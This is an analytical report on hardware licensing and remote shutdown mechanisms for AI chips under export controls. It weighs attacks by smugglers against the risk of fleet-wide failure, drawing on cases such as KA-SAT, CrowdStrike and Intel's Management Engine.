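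Exploiting the other weakness takes no special equipment. Suppose the manufacturer releases firmware version 9 with a flaw that lets a chip run without a licence, then fixes it in version 10. An honest owner installs version 10, which raises the chip's version counter and permanently blocks version 9. But a smuggler whose chip is still on version 8 can install version 9, which has a genuine signature, and never update again. Petrie acknowledges that smugglers could exploit a single bad release this way indefinitely. He recommends thorough testing before every release, outside auditors and payments to researchers who report flaws. These measures would make a bad release less likely, but they would not help once one was out.

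### Thousands of blocks in the silicon

Firmware licensing relies on a single check, so an attacker need only defeat that one. In the 2025 design, Petrie replaces it with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered across the chip. Each block generates its own nonce, verifies its own licence and keeps its own allowance. Each also performs a small function the chip needs. One block might add numbers, while another directs packets of data to the left if the address begins with 0 and to the right if it begins with 1. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing this job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

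Petrie argues that this reverses the usual odds in computer security. Normally an attacker needs to succeed only once, but here they would have to get past a very large number of blocks without damaging the functions those blocks control. The main type of block also contains no secrets to extract, because it needs only the authoriser's public key, which the manufacturer hardwires into the circuit. A shared controller collects the nonces and delivers the licences. It does not need to be secure, because a block would reject any altered licence.

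The blocks are small. The largest part is the circuit that verifies signatures, and Petrie cites a published design with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that is about 36,000 transistors. A random number generator can take as few as 70. Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

(40,000 × 10,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5% of the chip.

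This leaves only about 4,000 transistors in each block for everything except the signature check, so the tamper detectors and duplicate counters that Petrie also suggests may not fit. But even if the blocks were three times as large, they would need only 1.5% of the chip's transistors, so size is unlikely to be the obstacle. Placing the blocks could be harder, because Petrie concedes that thousands of extra circuits could complicate the chip's physical layout. The leading chip designers would have to do much of that layout work themselves.

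#### How many licences the blocks would need

The design fails if blocks repeat their nonces, because an owner could then reuse an old licence. Petrie uses 128-bit nonces, which have 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. A footnote in his paper puts the number of past licences at 36 trillion, on the assumption that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each receive two licences per block per day for five years. Those factors give a smaller number:

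10^3 × 10^6 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^12, or about 3.65 trillion.

The footnote's total would be right if each chip had 10,000 blocks, the figure Petrie uses when he calculates the area. His conclusion holds with either total. The chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10^26 with the smaller total and 1 in 10^25 with the larger. Even if all 10 billion blocks on a million chips generated a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of any match with those 36 trillion licences would be well under one in a million.

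This assumes that the numbers are random. A faulty generator could repeat numbers far sooner, and Petrie acknowledges that checking that one works properly can be difficult. He proposes combining several sources of randomness in each block.

The number of blocks matters more for the authoriser's workload. If each chip had 10,000 blocks and each block needed two licences a day, a million chips would need about 230,000 signatures every second. The private key would then be in constant use and could not stay in a vault.

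Owners would notice the traffic too. Petrie estimates that each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which is again consistent with roughly 1,000 blocks. Ten thousand blocks would produce 160 kilobytes per chip at each licence renewal, or 16 gigabytes for a data centre with 100,000 chips. Some operators keep their data centres offline to prevent leaks, and they may not want to export large files of random-looking numbers, which could conceal stolen data.

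If a chip needs every security block to work, honest owners also face a risk, because one block that wrongly refuses to work can make the chip unusable. With 10,000 blocks and a one-in-a-million chance that any given block is faulty, about 1% of chips would contain a bad one. Chip makers often route work around defects, but a smuggler could exploit a route around a security block. Petrie expects that the techniques that keep other standard circuits reliable would also work for these blocks.

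### When one flaw opens every chip

Chris Rohlf (2024), a security specialist, criticised the RAND and CNAS reports in April 2024. He had not seen either of Petrie's designs, but his main objection applies to both. A state that wants to get around the controls can acquire many of the chips, extract their firmware and search it for flaws. It will also try to steal the source code and break into the devices of the engineers who wrote it. CNAS had pointed to Apple's Secure Enclave as an encouraging precedent, and Rohlf agrees that it has largely held up. But he thinks anyone trying to defeat chip export controls would invest far more than people spend on unlocking iPhones. He therefore assumes the adversary will find and use any flaw, and concludes that the control would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value.

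What matters most to Rohlf is how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. It can be written as

total cost = *F* + *c* × *N*,

where *F* is the cost of discovering the method, *c* is the cost of applying it to one chip and *N* is the number of chips. In a class break, *c* is close to zero. Suppose that a state spends $100 million to find a software flaw that all the chips share. Spread over the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, this comes to about $215 a chip. If the state instead had to do $20,000 of delicate laboratory work on every chip, the same number would cost it more than $9 billion. Rohlf's own example of the expensive kind is a chip with a unique key that an attacker can extract only with custom equipment. He says that an attack whose cost rises in step with the number of chips is the best outcome a defender can hope for.

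Petrie's blocks considerably raise *c* for physical attacks. One attack briefly disturbs a chip's voltage, or aims a laser at the chip, so that a circuit skips a check. Suppose this worked on any single block 99.9% of the time. The chance of it working on all 10,000 in one attempt would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The attacker could try again on the blocks where it failed, which is why Petrie suggests detectors that cancel a block's allowance when they sense interference. An attacker could also edit the circuits with a focused ion beam, but this would take thousands of precise edits on each chip, right beside circuits that have to keep working, and the features on advanced chips are smaller than the most common tools can resolve.

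But the 1-in-22,000 figure holds only if the blocks fail independently, and a design error would affect all of them. If the signature circuit accepts a malformed licence, all 10,000 copies will accept it, on every chip of the same design. Repeating Clipper's short checksum thousands of times would not have made it any safer against Blaze's attack. The table sorts the attacks Petrie considers, and the possible design errors, by whether an attacker would have to repeat the work on each chip.

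| Weakness | Repeat the work on each chip? | Petrie's proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage or laser interference | Yes | Thousands of separate circuits, randomly timed checks, detectors |
| Edits to the circuits | Yes | Security circuits placed beside essential ones, duplicate counters |
| Error in the licence check | No | Several different designs of block |
| Predictable random numbers | No, if the fault is in the design | Several sources of randomness, some blocks that use counters |
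| A way to compute that avoids the blocks | No | Audit of the layout, with several blocks on every path |
| Broken signature method | No | Blocks with other algorithms, or with no cryptography |

Petrie's best answer to the shared flaw is to put several types of block on the same chip, so that an attacker would need a separate break for each type. One type would number its licences in permanent memory instead of using random numbers, which would take about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. Another type would share a secret key with the authoriser, in case quantum computers break the usual signature methods. However, someone could try to extract that key from the chip, a risk the main design avoids because it stores no secret there.

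A third type would use no cryptography. The manufacturer would store 10,000 secret bits in the block and give the authoriser a copy. Each month the block would request 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an owner who had recorded them all would know at most half of the secret, so a typical request would contain 25 unknown bits. Petrie calculates that guessing them would take about 2^25 tries, or a year at one try a second.

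That is too optimistic if the block makes a new request after each wrong guess, because some requests will ask mostly for bits that the owner already knows. On average, each bit has a three-in-four chance of being right, since the owner knows half of the bits and guesses half of the rest correctly. A whole answer then succeeds with probability (3/4)^50, or about 1 in 1.8 million, and the estimated time falls from a year to about three weeks. A larger secret would fix this. The mistake is small, but it would be expensive in a finished chip because every block of that type would contain it.

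Mixing the types makes a class break harder but not impossible. The same company would connect all of them to the rest of the chip, and a mistake in those connections could let an attacker bypass every type at once. A thief with the authoriser's keys would not need to break any of them. The silicon design also lacks firmware's one advantage, that the manufacturer can repair it for owners willing to update. Buyers would also need a way to check that the factory had built the blocks as designed. Petrie would do this by taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips.

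Rohlf and Petrie disagree partly because they have different adversaries in mind. The main threat in the 2025 paper is a secret non-government project with about $1 billion to spend that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a state that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious case, while Rohlf starts with that case. Rohlf also wants the control to have long-term value, whereas Petrie presented the firmware version as a partial solution that might make workarounds unreliable or very expensive.

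Petrie's standard seems reasonable for export controls. If a lock holds for two years before somebody breaks it, the smuggled chips will have lost much of their value because newer chips will have surpassed them. Rohlf's objection is much stronger when the lock is meant to halt dangerous AI work in an emergency or to enforce a treaty. A state that found a flaw would have strong reason to hide it and keep applying for licences. The authoriser would discover the flaw only when it withheld the licences and the chips kept running.

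### What engineers have built

Most of the parts of a licensing system exist separately. Chips already verify their firmware and keep counters that cannot go down, and engineers have published compact circuits for verifying signatures and generating random numbers. Neither of Petrie's papers reports a prototype of a complete system. Ma and Forzani cite a public code repository from 2026 by Petrie and Peter Drotos, *Security Block Architecture*, so work on the blocks has continued. No AI accelerator on the market is known to contain these blocks.

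Ma and Forzani propose slowing the chip's memory system rather than shutting down the whole chip. They object that a full shutdown also stops any harmless work on the chip and creates a single point of failure. They tested their proposal only in a simulation of an Nvidia A100, and they assumed that an attacker could not alter the hardware.

The closest thing to a working version is a small device described in *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026). It is built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Normally a processor starts a job on an accelerator by writing settings, such as where to find the data and how large the matrices are, and the accelerator runs whatever it receives. El-Hadedy put a gate between the processor and the accelerator. A separate board approves each job by encrypting the full list of 12 settings together with a sequence number. The gate checks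 the entire list, checks that the number is higher than any it has accepted before, marks the approval as used, and only then passes the settings on.

In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs, equivalent to 100 passes through the model, and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job. El-Hadedy also proved mathematically that the part of the circuit that releases jobs behaves correctly for every possible input. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of tests, and this kind of evidence would help against the shared design flaws that Rohlf describes.

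El-Hadedy's gate approves particular jobs, while offline licensing would approve an amount of computing, but both depend on hardware that accepts each approval once and refuses everything else. The larger difference is the attacker each must stop. El-Hadedy wanted to protect a device from its own faulty or hijacked software, so he assumed the attacker could not touch the hardware and did not test physical attacks. A reset erases the gate's secret key and its record of used approvals, so the design works only if someone trustworthy controls the reset. Offline licensing would have to withstand a smuggler's customer, who would control the reset, the power supply and the chip itself.

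## Disabling a whole fleet by attack, error or outage

Most attacks on a licensing system would keep a chip running without permission, but honest owners have more to fear from failures that stop chips that should be running. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each with a 1% chance of failing from an ordinary fault in a given year. About 1,000 will fail, scattered through the year, and the operator can keep spares. Now suppose that the chips never fail by themselves but all depend on one authoriser, which has a 1% chance of failing each year. The average loss is still 1,000 chips a year, but in most years no chips stop, and once every 100 years on average all 100,000 stop together, along with the spares.

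NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber, objects that kill switches "create single points of failure". One goal of Petrie's silicon design is to stop anyone from using the security blocks to prevent legitimate work. But having thousands of blocks on each chip doesn't help when the authoriser fails, because every block depends on the same authoriser.

### Stolen keys and lost keys

A failure has very different effects depending on whether a chip stops on command or needs permission to keep running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie co-wrote, also treats expiring licences as the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner can block a stop signal. A forged stop command would therefore do most harm to owners who keep their chips connected, such as cloud providers, and would not reach smugglers who keep theirs offline.

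| Event | Chip that obeys stop commands | Chip that needs licences |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the signing key | The thief can stop any chip that receives commands | The thief can keep any chip running |
| The authoriser loses its only key | Chips keep running, and nobody can stop them | Chips stop as their licences run out |
| The authoriser goes offline | Chips keep running | Chips stop as their licences run out |
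| The authoriser stops the wrong owner | Chips stop at once | Chips stop when the current licence runs out |
| The manufacturer signs faulty firmware | Chips may stop after installing it | Chips may stop after installing it |

Losing the key is the worst of these failures for a licensed chip. Petrie acknowledges that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys, the chips would be permanently disabled. In the silicon design, the matching public key is part of the circuit, so the authoriser could not simply switch to a new pair. Chips using the firmware version are easier to recover, because the manufacturer could sign a firmware update containing a new public key.

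That rescue makes the manufacturer's signing key more important. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, warns that a corrupt employee or someone who stole the key could make modified firmware look genuine. The warning is about firmware that unlocks chips, but the same key could sign firmware that disables them.

### Genuine commands from an intruder

An attacker who gets into the system that sends genuine commands does not need to steal a key. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders knocked tens of thousands of satellite internet modems offline across Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) traces the intrusion to a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect to a network from outside. From there, the intruders reached the part of the network used to manage modems and sent legitimate management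 commands to many home modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to get online. The number of modems online fell gradually at first, then large numbers dropped off within about 45 minutes.

Viasat found no damaged components or firmware tampering in the modems, and a factory reset could fully restore them. But within five weeks the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, because a new modem was the quickest fix for many customers. Replacing 30,000 AI accelerators would be far slower and more expensive, so a chip that needs a factory reset would be effectively unusable for some time.

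The attack on the modems is strong evidence against a networked stop command. Digital signatures would not have helped if the management system had automatically signed whatever its operators sent. An intruder in a licensing system could do similar damage by deleting an owner's record, but the chips would stop over several days, and somebody might notice and restore the record. However, the modems had no kill switch, and the intruders used ordinary maintenance functions. This suggests that data centres with remote management already run some of this risk.

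The attack affected only one group of home customers, on a part of the network that another company, Skylogic, was running for Viasat. Government customers, ships and aircraft using the same satellite kept their service. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote link to 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, but said in a statement carried by evwind.es that they were still generating power in automatic mode. About a month later, the company had reconnected just over half of them, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. If the turbines had needed to receive a new licence over that link every week, most of the 11 gigawatts would have been lost for weeks.

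### A faulty update from the right source

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a small file of new detection rules, and their computers began to crash. The software supplied 20 pieces of information for the rules to examine, but one of the new rules called for a 21st. The software read past the end of the list into memory it should not have accessed, and Windows shut down.

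CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mistake got through testing. Every earlier file had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the software had never needed to look there. The program that checked new files wrongly assumed the software would supply 21 items. CrowdStrike also sent the file to everyone without trying it on a small group first.

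The faulty CrowdStrike file was available for only 78 minutes, according to the times given in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, or more than 100,000 for each minute it was available. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. Ten days later, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

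Licence-checking firmware would have a similar position on AI chips, since one company would update privileged software on every chip of a given type. Recovery could be harder, because although CrowdStrike withdrew its bad file, an owner whose chip had raised its version counter could not go back to the old firmware. The manufacturer would have to write, test and sign a new version while the chips stood idle. However, data-centre operators normally decide when to install firmware, whereas CrowdStrike's file arrived automatically.

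CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers choose when to take them. Chip manufacturers could do the same with firmware. Neither precaution suits an emergency stop command, which is supposed to reach every chip quickly whether or not the owner agrees. Licences are safer in this respect because each chip receives its own, on its own schedule. If the authoriser began to issue defective licences, it would get some warning when the first few chips rejected them.

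### Locks on equipment already sold

Remote locks sometimes work as their supporters hope. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN that in 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved it more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where they found that somebody had locked it remotely. DW, relaying the CNN story, put the haul at 27 vehicles worth nearly $5 million. The account comes from one unnamed businessman. If it is right, the lock disabled a few machines that their owner knew were stolen and that the thieves had not cut off from the signal.

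A case involving solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels into household current, is closer to a failed licence check. In November 2024 some inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message to contact the dealer. The Chinese manufacturer, Deye, told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and that the message had appeared automatically, without any remote command. Deye's contracts prohibit distributors from selling models in the United States that lack American safety certification. Utility Dive, citing Reuters, reports instead that someone disabled inverters in the US and elsewhere from China. The public reports do not settle which account is right, and the affected households could hardly have told from the inverters themselves.

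The Deye case shows what can happen to buyers whose devices are disabled. Deye said it could not support the inverters because it did not sell them in the United States. Sol-Ark, an American company whose name appeared in the error message, said they were not its products, though it decided to offer the households a possible solution. Somebody who unknowingly bought a diverted AI chip from a reseller could end up in the same position. The case is no evidence of how a fleet-wide failure would go, because Deye counted only "a few" affected inverters.

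An authoriser could also shut down the chips of an owner who had done nothing wrong. Nvidia's auditors at first could not find roughly 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. If an authoriser had refused licences for them, it would have shut down tens of thousands of chips that Nvidia later said were not missing.

Permission can also lapse because nobody remembers to renew it. In March 2018, every Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset stopped working for most of a day. GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus Rifts stop working* (2018) attributes the failure to an expired software certificate. The headsets failed together because they all relied on the same certificate. Chip licences would expire on different dates, but the authoriser's own certificates might all expire at once.

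### A two-day outage

Suppose that a licence lasts seven days, that chips renew only when it runs out, and that the renewal dates are spread evenly over the week. One-seventh of the fleet then needs a new licence each day. If the authoriser is offline for *D* days and a licence lasts *T* days, the share of chips that have stopped by the end is

*D* / *T* = 2/7, or 29%.

The fleet loses less work than this, because some chips stop only minutes before the authoriser returns. The average chip loses *D*²/(2*T*) = 4/14 of a day, or about 14% of the two days.

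This average is misleading for a large training job, because the job's chips have to work together. If 10,000 chips share a job and their renewal dates are evenly spread, one licence runs out about every 60 seconds. The job would lose its first chip about a minute into the outage, and the operator would have to keep dropping chips as their licences ran out or halt the job. It would be better to give all the chips in a job the same renewal date, because the two-day outage would then stop about two jobs in seven and leave the others untouched.

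Renewing early helps much more. Suppose every chip renews to the full seven days when half its licence is left. Every chip then has between 3.5 and 7 days remaining when an outage begins, so none stops in the first 3.5 days. A five-day outage stops 43% of the fleet, compared with 71% if chips renew only at expiry. A seven-day outage stops every chip under either rule.

Early renewal also lets a stolen chip run for longer. If the authoriser stops renewing its licence immediately, the chip runs for another 5.25 days on average, instead of 3.5. The authoriser also has to sign twice as often. For export controls, less than two extra days matter little, since a smuggler wants years of use. The delay matters more if the purpose is to halt a dangerous AI system in an emergency.

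Petrie's silicon design works slightly differently, because it counts operations instead of days. A "seven-day" licence would last seven days at full load and about fourteen at half load. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip powers on. If a data centre loses power while the authoriser is down, every affected chip stays stopped until the authoriser is back, however recently the chip's licence was renewed. A storm or a cyberattack could easily cut power and communications together. Operators would also have to avoid switching machines off for repairs while the authoriser was down.

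A power cut also has a delayed effect. The chips' new licences all start running at nearly the same time, so their renewal dates are no longer spread over the week. If licences are renewed only when they expire, a second outage seven days later could stop the entire data centre within hours. The operator could prevent this by renewing some of the licences early.

Petrie's firmware version handles a power cut better, because a chip that loses the rest of its current licence can start the next one it has stored.

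### Sharing and copying the keys

Petrie's main protection against a stolen key is a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to sign a licence. The 2024 paper suggests requiring two-thirds of a group of approved regulators, for example, so a thief would have to steal from more than one of them.

A badly chosen quorum makes it easier to lose the key. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, divided the key to its election results among three trustees, and all three parts were needed to read the votes. One trustee lost his part, so the association had to cancel the election. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier 2025) reports that the association would rerun the vote with a system that needs only two of the three parts.

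To estimate roughly how such a change would affect chip licences, suppose each of three key holders has a 1% chance of losing a key and a 1% chance of having it stolen, and that all these events are independent.

| Keys needed to sign | Chance that losses stop every chip | Chance that thieves get enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 34 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any two | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |

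Owners should prefer the two-key version, because losing the licence keys would stop their chips, while theft of the keys would not. The authoriser might reasonably prefer the other version.

Quorums can make a fleet easier to stop when its chips need licences to keep running. Under a two-of-three rule for stop commands, two parties must agree before anything stops, whereas a quorum for licences requires the parties to agree before the chips can continue. If all three must sign, any one of them can stop the fleet by refusing or not answering. To guarantee that chips stop only when all three want it, each party would need the power to issue licences alone, and a thief would then need only one key to issue them.

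In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) found no detailed design for sharing the power to disable chips among several countries, and no prototype of a related scheme in which several parties would jointly approve a training run. Engineers already know how to split a key, but agreeing on what should happen when one party does not respond is harder, and that question is still open.

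Petrie also proposes separate keys for different batches of chips. If each of 20 batches had its own key, one theft or loss would affect 5% of the chips. But there would be more keys to look after, and if each had a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one would rise to 18%. The total expected loss is the same, and most owners would accept more small failures to avoid a complete one. Separate keys would not help an operator whose chips all came from one batch, though, and they would not help anyone if the authoriser kept all 20 in the same building.

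To guard against the destruction of keys, Petrie would store several encrypted copies in different regions, with strict control over who can enter each site. Every extra copy gives thieves another target, but this is a good trade for the same reason as the two-key quorum. He would also keep the keys in hardware security modules, which are hardened devices that sign messages without revealing the key. These make a key hard to copy, but they do not stop an intruder who can tell the device what to sign, which is roughly how the KA-SAT attackers worked.

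### Getting licences through in an emergency

Petrie proposes dealing with a broken connection through licences that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or hand-carried storage devices. The files are small enough for this, since at Petrie's estimate of 10 kilobytes per chip, the requests from 100,000 chips would fit into one gigabyte. A courier would have to take them to the authoriser and bring the licences back, which a well-prepared operator could probably arrange within the 3.5 days that early renewal guarantees. Satellite links are a useful alternative to cables, but attackers can reach those too, as they did with KA-SAT.

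Emergency delivery doesn't help if the authoriser has stopped working. A second signing centre with its own staff and power supply would solve this problem, provided the two centres ran different software. Otherwise, one faulty update could disable both, as a CrowdStrike update disabled millions of separately owned computers.

None of these measures corrects a mistaken revocation, because the keys and the network are working normally and the authoriser has made the wrong decision. The owner needs to learn of the refusal early and have somebody to appeal to. Early renewal helps here too, because a refusal at half-life leaves the owner 3.5 days to prove where the chips are, while a refusal at expiry comes when the chips have already stopped. An authoriser could also require a second official to approve any refusal that affects more than, say, 1,000 chips. These rules protect against honest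 mistakes but not against an authoriser that intends to misuse its power.

### Fail-open or fail-closed

Enercon's turbines were fail-open, which was sensible because nobody was trying to smuggle them. Offline licensing has to be fail-closed. A grace period after expiry does not avoid the choice between the two, because it only lengthens the licence, including for smugglers.

Slowing the chip down gradually, as Ma and Forzani propose, is a possible compromise. A mild slowdown would let an honest owner keep working through an outage, but a smuggler could tolerate it too. RAND's version, which cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance, would deter the smuggler, but it would be little better than a shutdown for a hospital that needed its results that day, although the operator might be able to save work in progress.

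A more promising option in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* is to require licences only for particular high-risk actions, such as very large training runs. An outage would then delay some new projects, while hospitals and banks kept using the models they already had. This option would suit a treaty on training better than it would suit export controls, because a smuggled chip could still do any work that didn't need a licence. The chip would also have to recognise a high-risk action reliably, which is much harder than counting operations.

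Owners who cannot tolerate any interruption might want to store emergency licences. The silicon design prevents this, because each licence must match a random number that the chip has not yet generated. The firmware version would allow it, and the authoriser could limit stored licences to customers whose premises it regularly inspects. The authoriser would still have to decide how many weeks of running time it would risk giving a customer who turned out to be a smuggler.

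## Intel's Management Engine as a precedent for privileged processors

Licensing would give one small part of a chip power over the rest, and chip makers have built such privileged components before. The best documented example is Intel's Management Engine, a separate processor that Intel has put in most of its chipsets since 2008. It runs before the main processor, can reach almost all the data on the computer, and accepts only code that Intel has signed. Researchers have spent years attacking it, so its history is a fair test of the claim that such components are dangerous.

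### A second computer inside the computer

Intel's Management Engine is part of the chipset, which connects the main processor to the disks, keyboard, network and other devices. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, published by the security company Positive Technologies, describes version 11 of the engine, whose firmware the company's researchers took apart. The engine has its own 32-bit processor core, based on Intel's old 486, and runs a modified version of the MINIX operating system. Code in permanent memory checks Intel's signature on the firmware, which then sets up the clocks and power and starts the main processor. A computer without valid engine firmware will not start.

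On many business computers the engine also runs Active Management Technology (AMT), which gives a company's IT staff remote control. If a laptop in a branch office no longer starts, a technician at headquarters can use AMT to switch it on over the network, see its screen and reinstall its operating system without visiting the office. AMT can do this because the engine has its own network access and, as *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* (Ermolov and Goryachy, 2017) points out, can work while the main processor has no power. The company first has to set up AMT and choose a password.

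Intel found other uses for the engine, such as protecting the start-up sequence, holding keys for disk encryption and enforcing copy protection on video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, also lists an anti-theft module that could track a laptop's location and remotely erase its data. Ordinary computers therefore had features similar to the location check and the kill switch years before anyone proposed them for AI chips, though these earlier features were meant to serve the owner.

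### The flaws and the repairs

The case against Intel's Management Engine rests mostly on four examples from 2017 to 2020. Three were security flaws, and in the other, attackers used Active Management Technology (AMT) as Intel had designed it.

| Case | Access the attacker needed | Products affected | Could Intel patch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMT login flaw (May 2017) | A network connection to a computer with AMT set up, or an ordinary account on the computer | Business computers with first- to seventh-generation Core processors | Yes, through each computer maker |
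| AMT as a hidden channel (June 2017) | A foothold in the victim's network | A handful of computers | There was no flaw to patch |
| Code-execution flaws (November 2017) | For most, physical access or deep control of the operating system | PCs, servers and small devices, including first- to eighth-generation Core | Yes, except on the oldest versions, but reinstalling old firmware could undo the patch |
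| Boot-ROM flaw (2019–20) | Physical access, or control of another component's firmware | Most Intel chipsets of the previous five years | Only partly on existing chips |

The login flaw, CVE-2017-5689, let an attacker get past AMT's password. Intel (2017) rated its severity 9.8 out of 10 and credited Maksim Malyutin of the security firm Embedi with reporting it. An intruder gained the same powers as the IT department. EFF said these included installing a new operating system and, with some work, stealing disk-encryption passwords. But the intruder could not read the computer's memory directly or run their own code on the engine.

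According to Techdirt's *Recent Intel Chipsets Have A Built-In Hidden Computer*, the login flaw had gone unnoticed for seven years. Intel then produced corrected firmware for every affected generation, but owners had to wait for their computer's manufacturer to adapt and release it. CERT/CC's *Intel Active Management Technology (AMT) does not properly enforce access control* (2017) records that Dell planned its first updates for 17 May, more than two weeks after the announcement, while Toshiba expected to finish by July. Dell said at the time that it knew of no attacks, but CIRCL's database entry *CVE-2017-5689 (GCVE-0-2017-5689)* (2017) includes a February 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as active.

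The code-execution flaws were more serious because they let an attacker run code on the engine itself, where neither the user nor the operating system could see it. Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies reported the first of them in June 2017, and Intel published its advisory, SA-00086, almost five months later. Intel had by then done its own review of the firmware, and it attributed only three of the advisory's eight entries to the two researchers. Intel (2017) warned that an attacker could also impersonate the engine, which would undermine attestation on that computer. On an AI chip, the equivalent would be a false report to a regulator about what the chip was running.

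These flaws were harder to exploit than the login flaw. According to Intel's guidance for customers, if the manufacturer had write-protected the firmware as Intel recommended, an attacker had to connect equipment to the memory chip that stored it. Otherwise the attacker needed control of the operating system's core. One of the flaws could be exploited over the network, but only by someone with an AMT administrator's password.

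Intel's patches did not fully fix the problem. Intel planned no update for versions 6 and 7, which it no longer supported. Ermolov and Goryachy also objected that the engine's permanent start-up code allowed older firmware, so someone with the right access could reinstall a vulnerable version. Intel later added hardware that blocks this, but four of the eight chipset families listed in Intel (2020) do not support it, and in three of the others the computer maker had to enable it during manufacturing. Nvidia's H100 has this protection, which is an advantage over the older Intel chips.

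#### The flaw in permanent memory

The boot-ROM flaw, CVE-2019-0090, left the engine's working memory unprotected for several hundred microseconds at startup. The engine normally blocks other parts of the chipset from reading or changing this memory, but on the affected chips that protection was off until the start-up code turned it on. Another component could use that gap to take control of the start-up code and obtain the engine's most important keys.

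Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* warned that a thief with these keys could decrypt stored data and pass off one computer as another. Intel replied that updated firmware blocked the known attacks, and that the researchers had used a machine whose manufacturer had not applied the final security settings. Both accounts are accurate, since nobody can rewrite the start-up code on chips already sold, but firmware can close some of the routes to it. Intel removed the gap in newer chips by having the guard on from the start.

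The damage would have spread slowly because each computer has its own keys. In the terms of Rohlf's objection to licensing, the attack required substantial work on each machine. However, Intel encrypts the keys stored in each chip with another key shared by the whole chipset family, so a thief who learned that key would have less work to do on the next chip. According to Intel's security bulletin *IPAS* (2020), the company knew of no real-world attacks using the flaw. The bulletin adds that Intel itself had found 87% of the engine-related vulnerabilities it addressed in 2019.

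#### Attackers who used AMT as designed

In June 2017 Microsoft reported that a well-resourced group it calls PLATINUM had been moving files through AMT. The group had already broken into its victims' networks in South and Southeast Asia. AMT can carry text between a computer and a remote administrator without involving the operating system, so firewalls and monitoring software on the computer could not detect this traffic. As with the Greek wiretaps, the intruders used a legitimate privileged function for their own purposes.

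Intel is still disclosing flaws in the engine and AMT. In August 2026 Intel (2026) reported one in AMT that lets an attacker on the network cause a denial of service without logging in. It affects chips as old as Skylake, which went on sale in 2015. Intel scored the flaw as having no effect beyond the vulnerable system, which suggests that an attack disables remote management and leaves the rest of the computer running. On the same day Intel (2026) announced a flaw in the engine's firmware that an attacker can exploit only with privileged access to the computer. It affects products from eighth-generation Core processors to the recent Core Ultra Series 2. Intel's employees found both flaws, and firmware updates are available.

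### The dispute over switching it off

Within days of the login flaw becoming public, EFF asked Intel to document the engine's software modules, let customers audit the secret code, and provide a supported way to disable the engine. It also asked for a minimal version that provided only start-up protection, for people who relied on the engine for that. Without these changes, EFF doubted that Intel processors were appropriate for many kinds of critical infrastructure. According to Techdirt, Google was looking to remove the engine from all its servers.

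Owners had already tried to remove the Management Engine. One free tool deleted most of its firmware, but Positive Technologies reported that the computer might then shut down after about 30 minutes because the engine had registered a failure. A licensed AI chip would respond in much the same way if its owner interfered with it.

In August 2017 Positive Technologies announced that it had found an undocumented setting that stops the engine once the main processor has started. A label in Intel's configuration files tied the setting to High Assurance Platform, a security programme linked to the National Security Agency (NSA). Intel confirmed the connection and said it had made the change at the request of equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the programme. It added that this was "not an officially supported configuration". The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret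 kill switch* (2017) reports the same statement. The setting was only a partial remedy because the engine's earliest code still has to run. The flaws Ermolov and Goryachy found were in that code, so turning the setting on did not protect against them.

Some official customers could therefore get an option that EFF was still requesting for everyone else. The same temptation would arise with AI chips, because a government that required licences would probably want its own military and intelligence chips to run without them. If the manufacturer did this with a hidden setting, buyers of smuggled chips would look for it and might find it, since three outside researchers found Intel's. Making the exempt chips physically different would be safer but would cost more.

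Intel denies that the engine is a backdoor. TechRepublic's *Is the Intel Management Engine a backdoor* quotes Steve Grobman, a senior Intel technologist, as writing that "Intel does not put back doors in its products" and that its products do not give Intel access without the user's explicit permission. The claim about permission is reasonable for AMT, which a company chooses to set up, but less convincing for the engine AMT runs on, which comes with the computer, runs code the owner cannot read, and has no supported way to be turned off.

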